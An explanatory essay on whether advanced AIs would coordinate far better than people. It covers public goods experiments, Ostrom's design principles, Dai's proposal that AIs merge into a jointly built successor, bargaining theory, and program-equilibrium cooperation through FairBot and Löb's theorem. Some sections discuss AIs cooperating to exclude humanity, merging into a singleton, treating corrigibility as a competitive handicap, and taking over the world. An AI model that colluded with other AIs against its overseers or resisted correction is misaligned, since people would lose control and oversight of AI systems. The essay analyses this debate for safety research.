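# Would AI systems be far better than humans at social coordination, making norms and forming governments?

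## What is being claimed, and what would "better than humans" mean?

Social coordination means several agents choosing actions that fit together, so that each does better than if all acted separately. People manage it when they honour a contract or pay taxes for a common defence. They also often fail, as when fishing fleets empty shared waters or countries fight wars that leave both sides poorer than a settlement would have. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have discussed since at least 2009 whether advanced AIs would fail less. The question is now practical too, because companies already run AI systems as agents, which take actions over many steps and often work in teams.

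The strong claim is that advanced AIs would coordinate with one another far more easily than people do, and on a larger scale. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, made this claim in 2019, giving the example that AIs might merge by adopting a compromise set of goals and acting as one. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots, so long as the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would have no use for such laws. On this view, AIs would hardly need better governments than ours, since they would have little left to govern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in 2022. He argued that if twenty superintelligences (AIs far beyond people at nearly everything) shared a world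 with humanity, the natural outcome would be that they cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

The human-level view expects no such gap, at least from systems like today's. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) considers what would happen if developers built AI with general human-level ability from language models, which are programs trained to continue human text. Byrnes does not "particularly expect" such AIs to have systematically more wisdom, cooperation or coordination than people, which fits Byrnes's wider opinion that these models get their abilities mostly by imitating humans. But this is one remark in a long essay about something else, and Byrnes doubts that language models will reach that level at all. The two camps are also partly discussing different systems. Yudkowsky has superintelligences in mind and Byrnes has language models near human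 ability, so both could be right.

### Four abilities under one word

Much of the debate uses "coordination" for largely unrelated abilities. The simplest is settling on a convention, a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others do, such as driving on one side of the road. Nobody gains by breaking a convention like that, so it needs no enforcement. The only difficulty is getting everyone to adopt the same one. A norm is a shared rule of behaviour that people disapprove of or punish others for breaking, and norms matter most where somebody would gain by breaking them.

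Bargaining is deciding how to divide the gain from cooperating. Two sides can both want a deal and still lose it while haggling over the shares. Keeping agreements is a separate problem, and people who bargain easily can still fail at it. In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit everyone fails because nobody can guarantee that they will keep it.

Dai gave an example with two countries. Both know that A would conquer B with 90 percent probability in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead and letting A take over on nine of the faces. These terms are easy to work out, but nothing stops A from invading anyway if B wins the roll. That would raise B's chance of losing its independence from 90 to 99 percent, so B has no reason to agree to the roll.

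The example came up because a critic of Dai thought bargaining was a big obstacle to human cooperation and asked what would make it easier for AIs. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem, and pointed to large companies, where shirking, the effort of monitoring for it and internal politics get worse with size. Everyone there might gladly agree to stop, but nobody can enforce the agreement. If Dai is right, AIs could bargain no better than people and still coordinate far better, provided they had an easier way to enforce agreements.

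The last ability is building institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules, with ways to monitor, enforce and change them. A government is an institution with recognised authority to make and enforce rules for a whole group. Building institutions is harder than striking a deal because the rules have to outlast the people who agreed on them and keep working despite cheating and unforeseen circumstances.

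### A game with a dilemma in it

A social dilemma is a situation where each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates. Economists study it with the public goods game. Four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whether they gave or not. Each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

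| What the players do | Each giver ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give everything | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give, one keeps | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One gives, three keep | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by giving them. Keeping them earns 44 instead of 32 if the others give all of theirs, and 20 instead of 8 if the others give nothing. Players who care only about their own earnings will give nothing and finish with 20 each, although they would each have had 32 if everyone had given everything.

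### What people achieve

The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran this game with 112 students. Some kept the same three partners throughout, and others met a newly shuffled group every round. All of them played ten rounds of the plain game and ten rounds of a version with punishment, in which players saw what each member had given and could then pay to fine one another. One penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of those earnings.

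Selfish players would never spend money on a fine in the last round, and working backwards from there shows that they would never do so earlier either. So the textbook prediction is that nobody gives, with or without punishment. Without punishment, this was nearly right. By the last round the shuffled players gave 1.9 tokens on average and the fixed groups 3.2. With punishment the averages were 12.3 and 18.2, and in the fixed groups 82.5 percent of players gave all 20 tokens in the last round and nobody gave zero.

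The same people played under both sets of rules, and their giving jumped or fell as soon as the rules changed. The pattern of fines also looks a lot like a norm. The further a player's giving fell below the group's average, the more heavily others fined that player, and in the fixed groups a fined player gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

Punishment was expensive, however. In the first round with fines, groups earned roughly 40 percent less than in the game without them. Fixed groups earned more than in that game from the fourth round, and shuffled groups only from the ninth. By the last round, the gain was about 20 percent for fixed groups and 10 percent for shuffled ones. Under the game's payoff rules, giving at those levels would have raised earnings by about 40 and 30 percent if fines had cost nothing, so punishment still used up half or more of the gain. An AI group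 could hardly improve on the giving itself, since every member gave everything in the last round in five of the ten fixed groups, but it could reach that level of giving at a much lower cost.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the same problem through fieldwork on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which many people share and can ruin by overuse. In laboratory experiments she ran with Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight players divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group did best when it put 36 tokens in total into the resource. Theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and the actual players put in even more.

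Face-to-face talk between rounds raised earnings strongly, even though nothing held the players to their promises. Fines without talk raised gross earnings, but the players overused them and their net earnings fell. Groups that talked first and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the maximum after subtracting the fines. Rules imposed from outside can do worse than talk alone. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game in Colombian villages that depend on shared resources. Villagers took more where the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, than where people could simply discuss the matter.

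Ostrom and her colleagues also screened more than 500 case studies of real communities for those detailed enough to compare. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among the 12 that government agencies ran. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation. Published case studies are not a random sample, so these proportions are poor evidence of how often communities succeed, and Ostrom stressed that many groups had tried and failed. The successful cases do refute the older idea that people cannot escape a social dilemma without a ruler.

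She first looked for particular rules that went with success and had to give up, because the rules differed too much from place to place. What long-lived arrangements had in common was more general, and she called these features design principles. In the plain wording of *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, they begin with clearly defined boundaries, both of the resource and of the group with rights to it. The full set runs roughly as follows:

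1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
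7. The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, governance has several layers, one inside another.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested these principles. In two-thirds of them, lasting systems had most of the features and failed ones did not. Several of the principles depend on members staying around and being recognisable to others, which is true of farmers on a canal but not necessarily of software.

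### Better than whom, and per what?

A human baseline is the result that people achieve on the same task under the same conditions, and it depends mostly on those conditions. In one small game with students from the same pool, average giving in the last round ranged from 1.9 to 18.2 tokens out of 20, depending on whether players kept the same partners and could fine each other. A team of AI agents that gave 10 tokens on average would be far above the lower figure but well below the higher one.

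Doing better than unorganised strangers is therefore a low bar, which ordinary human institutions clear. Well-run human organisations are a more demanding comparison. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews experiments going back to the 1920s in which groups mostly outperformed individuals at puzzles, mazes and estimates. One experiment, from 2010, is directly relevant to the strong claim because it found that a group's performance across tasks depended more on its members' ability to coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence.

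Commenters on the AI Impacts article proposed still higher standards, including a large scientific institute, a nation state and all of human science over the past hundred years. Another commenter pointed out that even admired organisations are far from perfect. A company's share price, for example, often jumps when it drops a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years. So even good human institutions leave room for improvement, probably more in large organisations than in a four-player game.

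The comparison also depends on whether performance is measured per decision, per hour or per dollar. Per decision, AIs are better if they reach better agreements than people with the same information and the same number of moves. Per hour or per dollar, they could do better without being any wiser. Fehr and Gächter needed about two hours and spent an average of $34 per student on one session of twenty rounds. AI agents could get through those rounds in far less time, even if they learned to cooperate no faster per round than the students and wasted just as much on fines at first. Dai's version of the claim is about cost and scale, so such an advantage would support it. But it would not show that AIs are better at designing a constitution, where the hard part may be waiting to see which rules fail.

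The AIs' goals matter as well. Suppose four copies of one model play the public goods game, and all aim to make the group's total as high as possible. They face no dilemma because every token in the pot becomes 1.6, so each copy gives everything without any need for trust, norms or punishment. The group's perfect score results from shared goals and is very weak evidence of skill at cooperation.

If each copy has a different owner and is told to earn as much as possible for that owner, the payoffs in the table apply again, and the copies need some reason to rely on one another even though they run identical code. Four different models from rival companies face the same payoffs and have less basis for predicting what the others will do. People need governments mostly because their interests differ, so groups of agents with different owners are the fairer test of whether AIs could govern themselves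 better than people do.

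## Why might advanced AIs coordinate at much lower cost than people?

The idea that AIs might merge predates Dai's 2019 post on its consequences. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list about advanced AI, started from ordinary companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and some good deals never happen because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger removes some of these problems but brings agency costs: managers and staff pursue their own ends at the owners' expense, and somebody has to keep watching them for as long as the company exists.

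Dai thought that two AIs facing the same choice would have a better option. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes that represent what each AI wants) and give it all their information and property. The new AI would have no goals beyond the agreed one, so nobody would need to supervise it. The two AIs would only have to check once, while building it, that it would pursue that goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

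AIs that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, if a trusted third party checked that they had done it. Dai suspected that merging would turn a society of AIs into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. Self-rewriting might leave two groups, because no third party would remain to check them.

The 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* and Dai's replies to its critics turned this into a general argument. It starts from the claim that most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values. People whose values differ can still make deals, but many useful deals are impossible to enforce. Universities, for instance, can easily reward academics for publishing papers but not for working on the most important problems, so academics produce a lot of papers. Merging would remove both problems, because the merged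 agent would have one set of values and no separate parties who could break a deal. Since being able to coordinate easily is a big competitive advantage, AIs that can merge should also tend to displace those that can't.

Dai inferred from this that making AIs corrigible, so that they let people shut them down or change how they work, might put them at a disadvantage. A corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that isn't corrigible or that answers to different people. This also limits the forecast, because AIs that people keep firmly under control would miss most of the coordination gains Dai describes, and developers try to keep today's agents under control.

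A participant in another discussion on LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted, suggested that two AIs could merge by first bargaining over a design and then building the new AI in a place they both monitor. They would gradually transfer their resources to it and finally shut themselves down. Neither would have to prove it was trustworthy, as long as they arranged each step so that cheating would help the other side. That condition is demanding, and the participant did not work out a scheme that meets it.

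### What a merged AI would want

In the simplest version, the merged AI maximises

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the founders' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. There is a good mathematical reason for this form, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that if the parties share the same beliefs, a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum like this one for some choice of weights. So two AIs with the same beliefs can limit their bargaining to the weights, plus a rule for breaking ties.

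In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values no cake at 0, half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the robot scores giving Alice everything at 30w, giving Bob everything at 30(1 − w), and splitting the cake at 20. It therefore splits the cake when w is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives all of it to one person.

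The robot shares the cake only because each person values the first half more than the second. If every slice were worth the same, the robot would give the whole cake to whoever had the slightly larger weight. A commenter on Dai's post similarly worried that if one founder's goal proved much easier to achieve than the other's, the merged AI might ignore the harder goal completely, even if the two had equal weight.

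The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Doubling every number in Bob's utility function would describe the same preferences but double his influence over the robot, so a weight means nothing until the parties agree on a scale. Bargaining theory usually settles this using each side's fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If Alice and Bob both get nothing when talks fail, this rule splits the cake, with gains of 20 each, and equal weights produce the same result.

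Suppose instead that Alice could get cake worth 15 elsewhere. Nash's rule then gives her a one in four chance of the whole cake and otherwise half of it, so she expects 22.5 and Bob expects 15. Her better fallback raises her weight to exactly two thirds, where the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving her all of it. The weight alone therefore doesn't determine the lottery, and the parties also have to agree on how the robot breaks ties. Merging lets them carry out a bargain, but they must first accept Nash's rule or some other rule for choosing one.

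### When the founders disagree about the facts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights fail when the parties have different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. Both would prefer a bet in which the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, against 20 from a guaranteed split. Every robot with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

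The robot must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had given to what the robot then observed. It must also use each party's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that party. If the starting weights are equal and the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling.

| What the robot sees | Weight on Alice | Score: all to Alice | Score: split | Score: all to Bob |
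|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| A red cake | 0.9 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| A green cake | 0.1 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

Small disagreements may not change the outcome. If Alice were only 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, the weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot would still split the cake. This is the right choice because a bet at those odds would be worth only 18 to each of them, less than the split is worth.

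The rule looks like Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising beliefs in light of evidence. Critch's proof shows why: the robot behaves as if a coin toss at the start had decided whether it lives in the world as Alice sees it, where only her wishes count, or the world as Bob sees it, where only his do. It treats everything it observes as evidence about how the coin landed. So the merged AI is still a single coherent agent, but its goal differs from the one in Dai's 2008 message, which proposed averaging the founders' beliefs and averaging their goals. An AI built that way would think red and green equally likely, split the cake, and leave both founders with 20 instead of 27.

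Disagreement makes a merger more attractive at the outset, since each founder expects to win the bets, but the loser's losses can be severe. If five cakes in a row came out red, and both parties had treated the colours as independent, Alice's weight would be 59,049 times Bob's, and Bob would have strong reason to want to leave. Critch and Russell say that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled, and that the parties to a real agreement usually go on existing alongside the agent that serves them. AIs that had shut themselves down could not go back on the deal, but human owners could.

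The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has stopped changing its mind in response, an assumption Critch calls critical. Dai knew of the result and thought AIs could get around the complication by using decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents using such a procedure can merge into a third that also uses it. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whichever overall policy looked best before it observed anything, might already qualify, but had not spent much time on the question.

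Critch's parties are mostly people. The examples include a couple with a domestic robot and two nations that might build a powerful AI together rather than race each other. Preventing such a race was the main motive for the work. If machines that reliably serve several parties become possible, people will be able to use them too. AIs would keep an advantage only to the extent that they could hand over control to such machines more completely than people can, or state their goals more exactly.

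### The price of a war

To make Dai's example of the two countries concrete, suppose everything they could fight over is worth $20 trillion. A would win a war with probability 0.9, and fighting would cost each side $1 trillion, so A expects 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion from war and B expects 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 trillion. Both would do better with any division that gives A between $17 trillion and $19 trillion. The $2 trillion between those limits is the combined cost of the war, and the countries would bargain over how to split it.

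Rolling a ten-sided die in place of the war would divide the saving equally, provided that both countries honoured the result.

| | A expects ($ trillion) | B expects ($ trillion) | Chance that A takes over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 17 | 1 | 90% |
| Agreed division, 18 to 2 | 18 | 2 | none |
| Die roll that both honour | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Die roll that only B honours | 19.7 | 0.1 | 99% |

Without enforcement, the die roll is useless to both sides. A would attack even after losing the roll, so B does better to fight at once, for an expected $1 trillion instead of $0.1 trillion. B would have no reason to honour a lost roll either, since fighting is worth an expected $1 trillion and surrender is worth nothing.

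The agreed division is more stable than the lottery. A holds 18 and would expect only 17 from attacking, so A leaves B alone even if nobody enforces the agreement. But if the land that B gives up raises A's chance of winning above 95 percent, A expects more than 18 from a war for the rest, and the deal fails. Dai considered a related scheme in which B lets A take over for certain in return for compensation. After the takeover, A could seize the compensation.

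A merger would deal with all these cases, because both countries would hand their armies to an agent that has no reason to reopen the question. The agent could even roll the die and stick to the result, which A and B can't promise each other to do. Critch's proofs assume a machine that can draw a random number at the start, use it to choose between two policies and never switch afterwards.

Enforcement problems aren't the only cause of war. A commenter on Dai's post argued that wars happen only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win. With these numbers, suppose that B wrongly puts its own chance of winning at 25 percent. B then expects 4 from fighting and A still expects 17, so no division of 20 can satisfy both. The same is true whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 110 percent. AIs that were good at comparing evidence might rarely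 disagree by that much. Another commenter replied that part of the ignorance comes from deliberate deception, and that as agents become more intelligent, their ability to detect deception may not improve any faster than their ability to deceive.

### Reasons that don't depend on merging

Dai also argued more generally that AI designers, or later competition among AIs, will be able to produce a much larger range of minds than biological evolution could. In Dai's view, some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than people, and designers will look for them because coordination is useful. Dai acknowledged that designers might have to trade some of this ability for something else they value, but saw no specific reason to expect that.

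A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that the wider search would make cooperative minds easier to find but doubted that cooperation necessarily gives a competitive advantage. Genes that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing can spread, and AIs might do the same. Dai answered that the advantage comes from cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual. This is a fair reply, but the argument then still depends on having such a mechanism. The range of possible minds is good evidence that people are not the best possible coordinators, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be or when it would open. The companies that choose which minds to build also want agents that serve their own customers, and those agents won't necessarily cooperate well with one another.

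Another commenter suggested that AIs might coordinate more easily because they could share the same goals. People care a great deal about their own experiences, status and survival, so their interests overlap only partly with those of any group they join. An AI that cared only about how many paperclips exist in the universe would not mind who made them, so a thousand such AIs would have no conflicting interests. Shared goals would be a huge advantage, but AIs working for different owners would not have them.

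AIs could also communicate more accurately than people, because an AI could keep an exact memory, state its preferences precisely and pass both on without loss. Dai suggested that an AI able to read its own utility function could put it straight into a formal bargaining rule such as Nash's. AIs might also inspect one another's code, an idea with its own set of theorems. Some writers expect AI to make large negotiations between human groups much easier even in the near term, by working through more data than human negotiators can and by acting as an intermediary that sees both sides' secrets without passing them on. If human groups negotiate better with these tools, AI groups would have to coordinate better still to outperform them.

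Superhuman ability may not by itself make AIs better than people at cooperating. A commenter objected that superhuman AIs would also be superhuman at cheating. Dai replied that AIs should be much better at cheating humans, but not necessarily at cheating each other, because they would also get better at detecting it. That seems right, but if deception and detection improve together, trust between AIs could end up about where trust between people is now. Dai's case therefore depends on something that favours the honest side, such as the chance to check a jointly built successor during construction.

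### Tigers, farmers and empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI development, supported Dai with historical comparisons. A tiger that attacks the smallest member of a group of hunter-gatherers must be bewildered when the whole group risks death to drive it off. Hunter-gatherers who raid a farming village face a punitive expedition, with horses and professional soldiers, that thousands of farmers spent years paying for. The European powers fought one another constantly, yet managed to divide much of the world among themselves. In Kokotajlo's view, a member of a Native American tribe would have been disastrously wrong to argue, as Hanson does about robots, that the laws Europeans used to keep peace with each other would protect the tribe too.

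The comparisons show that differences in coordination can be enormous, and that the weaker side may not foresee what will happen. All but the tiger comparison have people on both sides. Farmers had much the same brains as hunter-gatherers and got their advantage from taxes, storage, specialised soldiers and so on. So organisation can improve greatly without any change in the minds involved, which is good evidence that earlier organisation was not near its limit. It also suggests that the improvement came from institutions that took many generations to build.

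The series is weaker support for the idea that AIs would have almost no conflicts with one another. Someone replying to Kokotajlo noted that every group in the series could act together against a less organised one, but none achieved peace among its own members. The same person suggested that better-coordinated groups may face harder problems, because their world is larger and more complicated. Kokotajlo guessed that wars between AIs might at least be milder, perhaps with the losing side surrendering quickly once it could see it had lost, but was much less confident of this.

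The examples are also hand-picked. In the thirteenth century Mongol herders conquered farming states with many times their population, and European conquest owed a lot to disease and weapons. Kokotajlo himself later pointed out that Spanish conquistadors such as Cortés and Pizarro took over large territories while fighting other Spaniards, and he concluded that AIs might not need to coordinate very much to take over the world. If conquest doesn't require much coordination, the conquests are poor evidence of how well the conquerors coordinated.

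### Would shared values be enough?

Hanson found the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination "implausible on its face". He argued that many things besides shared values affect coordination, and that a group whose values match perfectly may still coordinate badly. Years later, in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) again found it implausible that AIs would all naturally merge and so escape the checks of competition.

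*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, an essay on the same forum, suggests what the other things might be. People evolved to coordinate by talking face to face in groups of very roughly 150, which is Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships one person can maintain. Cheap long-distance communication has since brought much larger coordination problems into daily life. Many of them are matching problems. Doily makers, for example, know that customers exist somewhere and have no conflict of values with them, but don't know how to find them.

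Hanson's objection puzzled Dai, who asked what the other factors were, since most real difficulties in coordinating seemed to come from differing values. Experiments on people suggest that both are partly right. The public goods game stops being a dilemma once the players share a goal, as Dai would expect. But in Ostrom's experiments, talk alone raised the players' earnings even though their interests still conflicted. Much of what had held them back was presumably uncertainty about what the others would do.

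Merging does little to solve the doily problem, because an AI that had absorbed every company in an economy would still need to find out who wants what and move that information to wherever it makes its decisions. It might do this far better than people do, but that would be due to faster communication and calculation rather than merging.

One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that an outcome that maximises some compromise of everyone's utility functions is simply an efficient outcome, and that the economist Ronald Coase had argued that people also reach efficient outcomes when there are no transaction costs. In practice, particular obstacles prevent this, so anyone arguing that AIs would coordinate more easily has to show which of those obstacles would shrink. Dai does this for enforcement and agency costs, but much less for information.

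### Minds without a utility function

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether AIs would have explicit utility functions. Even if an advanced AI behaved as though it were maximising something, its goal might be inside a neural network in a form that nobody can easily write down. Dai had expected this objection and had offered merging only as an example. Dai replied that AIs might not need to write their goals down, because they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode the goals and optimise a weighted average of the outputs. Dai added that if some AIs had goals too entangled to isolate, others of nearly equal intelligence with cleaner designs would merge and outcompete them.

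But adding up the outputs of two networks brings back the problem of scale, since one network's numbers may run larger than the other's. Dai conceded that to decide how much weight to give each network, the AIs would probably have to look inside them rather than treat them as black boxes. The prediction that cleaner designs will win also assumes that they will be nearly as capable as other designs. The most capable AIs so far are large neural networks, and nobody has managed to isolate their goals, if they have any in this sense.

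Ngo also argued that coordination could be harder for AIs than for people. Having a body makes it difficult for a person to stay anonymous or hide from the government, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break an agreement and disappear easily. AIs could also differ from one another much more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Dai replied with the argument about the range of possible minds, but the fact that some minds would coordinate well doesn't make the others easier to catch. The fines in Fehr and Gächter's experiment worked on players who could not leave the game and whose contributions everyone could see. AIs might recreate those conditions by requiring a deposit that a cheater would forfeit, but then they would need somebody to hold the deposits, much as people do.

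In 2023 a LessWrong user named Paulson challenged the claim that AIs could coordinate much more easily than people. Paulson argued that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, the idea that they could merge them is not much more plausible than the idea that humans could. Paulson compared AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but Paulson argued that humans are even more alike and still fight. An AI might test a copy of another AI in a sealed environment, but Paulson expected this to be as hard for AIs as it is for human researchers.

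Adele Lopez replied that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see that coordination gets them more of what they want and would be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. That may be true, but it assumes the ability Paulson was asking about. Another participant was not confident that AIs near human level would coordinate well, but expected vastly superhuman ones to be better at both testing and transparency. This participant advised against relying on either outcome.

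Dai argued more specifically that AIs that repeatedly improve themselves would probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit statement of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in what they want. Even without one, AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. Commenters on the 2019 post had mentioned rough human equivalents, including parenting and noble families arranging marriages to avoid damaging conflicts. Dai pointed out that parents usually hand over their resources as late as possible, while merging AIs would do so as soon as they could.

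The joint successor is the strongest form of the argument, since it doesn't require the founders to have neatly organised minds. But they must know how to build an AI that reliably has the goals they agreed on, and be able to confirm that they have succeeded. Human researchers are still working on that problem, and until somebody solves it, an AI that hands everything to a joint successor takes the same kind of risk as people who give power to an AI. The risk would probably be smallest for AIs with simple goals, which are easier to specify and check. Dai thought that such AIs, such as the standard example of a paperclip maximiser, would have an advantage in merging, and called this bad news because human values are not simple.

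## Can AIs trust each other because they can read each other's code or are copies?

AIs that can't or don't want to merge might still cooperate if each could check in advance what the other would do. The simplest setting for this idea is the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players choose at the same time and never meet again.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
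| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Player A gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if player B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each. People escape situations like this through reputations, contracts and fines, but those require repeated meetings or someone to enforce the rules. Software may have another way out, because one program can read another's code.

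### Programs that recognise themselves

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A computer then runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. This uses the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can inspect.

Suppose A and B both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If B switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and A's program defects, which leaves B with 1 at best. The same is true for A, so neither player can gain by changing programs alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. In this one, selfish players cooperate in a single meeting, with no punishment afterwards.

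Programs that cooperate only when their source code matches are fragile because they compare text rather than behaviour. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that even an added comment can make two of these programs defect against each other. Two companies that wanted to cooperate this way would first have to agree on every character of the code, which would already require most of the coordination.

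### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. Two programs can't both start by running each other to find this out, because neither would ever finish.

Their solution, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This may seem surprising, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

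The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true" can also prove C itself. Here, let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of C would include a proof that each FairBot cooperates. Each would find the part about its opponent, so both would cooperate. The system can verify from the code that a proof of C would make C true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove C.

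This looks like getting something for nothing, so it is worth seeing why the theorem holds. Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has one. Putting that together with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
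2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, the programs find it and do cooperate.
3. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly the sentence S, which means that steps 1 and 2 have just proved S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so the FairBots' searches succeed. The argument requires only that each program search for a proof and cooperate if it finds one. The two programs don't need to have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do some that use different proof systems.

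FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would have earned it 5. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate, so reading code well can help a program exploit others as well as cooperate with them.

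### Surprising failures

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limited the length of the proofs their programs search through. One program, "defect unless proof of cooperation", is essentially FairBot with such a limit. If the limit is high enough, it still cooperates with itself. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in this case, roughly 95 percent guessed that the search would reach its limit and the program would defect.

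Two copies of the opposite program, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. A proof that they will both defect would make them both defect, so by the same reasoning as before, such a proof exists and they find it. The outcome also depends on the limit on proof length. With a limit of 10 characters, this program cooperates even with one that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

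Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may get along mainly because they understand each other poorly, with each ready to turn hostile if it sees good evidence that the other will. Sharing more information could then start the conflict. If that is right, transparency can hurt agents that cooperate by default, even though it helps agents that need a reason to cooperate.

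Experts get these cases wrong too. Critch and colleagues also described a program designed to defect only in self-defence. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". As an easy exercise, they asked what happens when it plays a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved this wrong. In logic, a statement beginning "if I cooperate" is automatically true when I don't cooperate. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove the statement it is looking for, which would make it defect. Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect, even though its opponent always cooperates.

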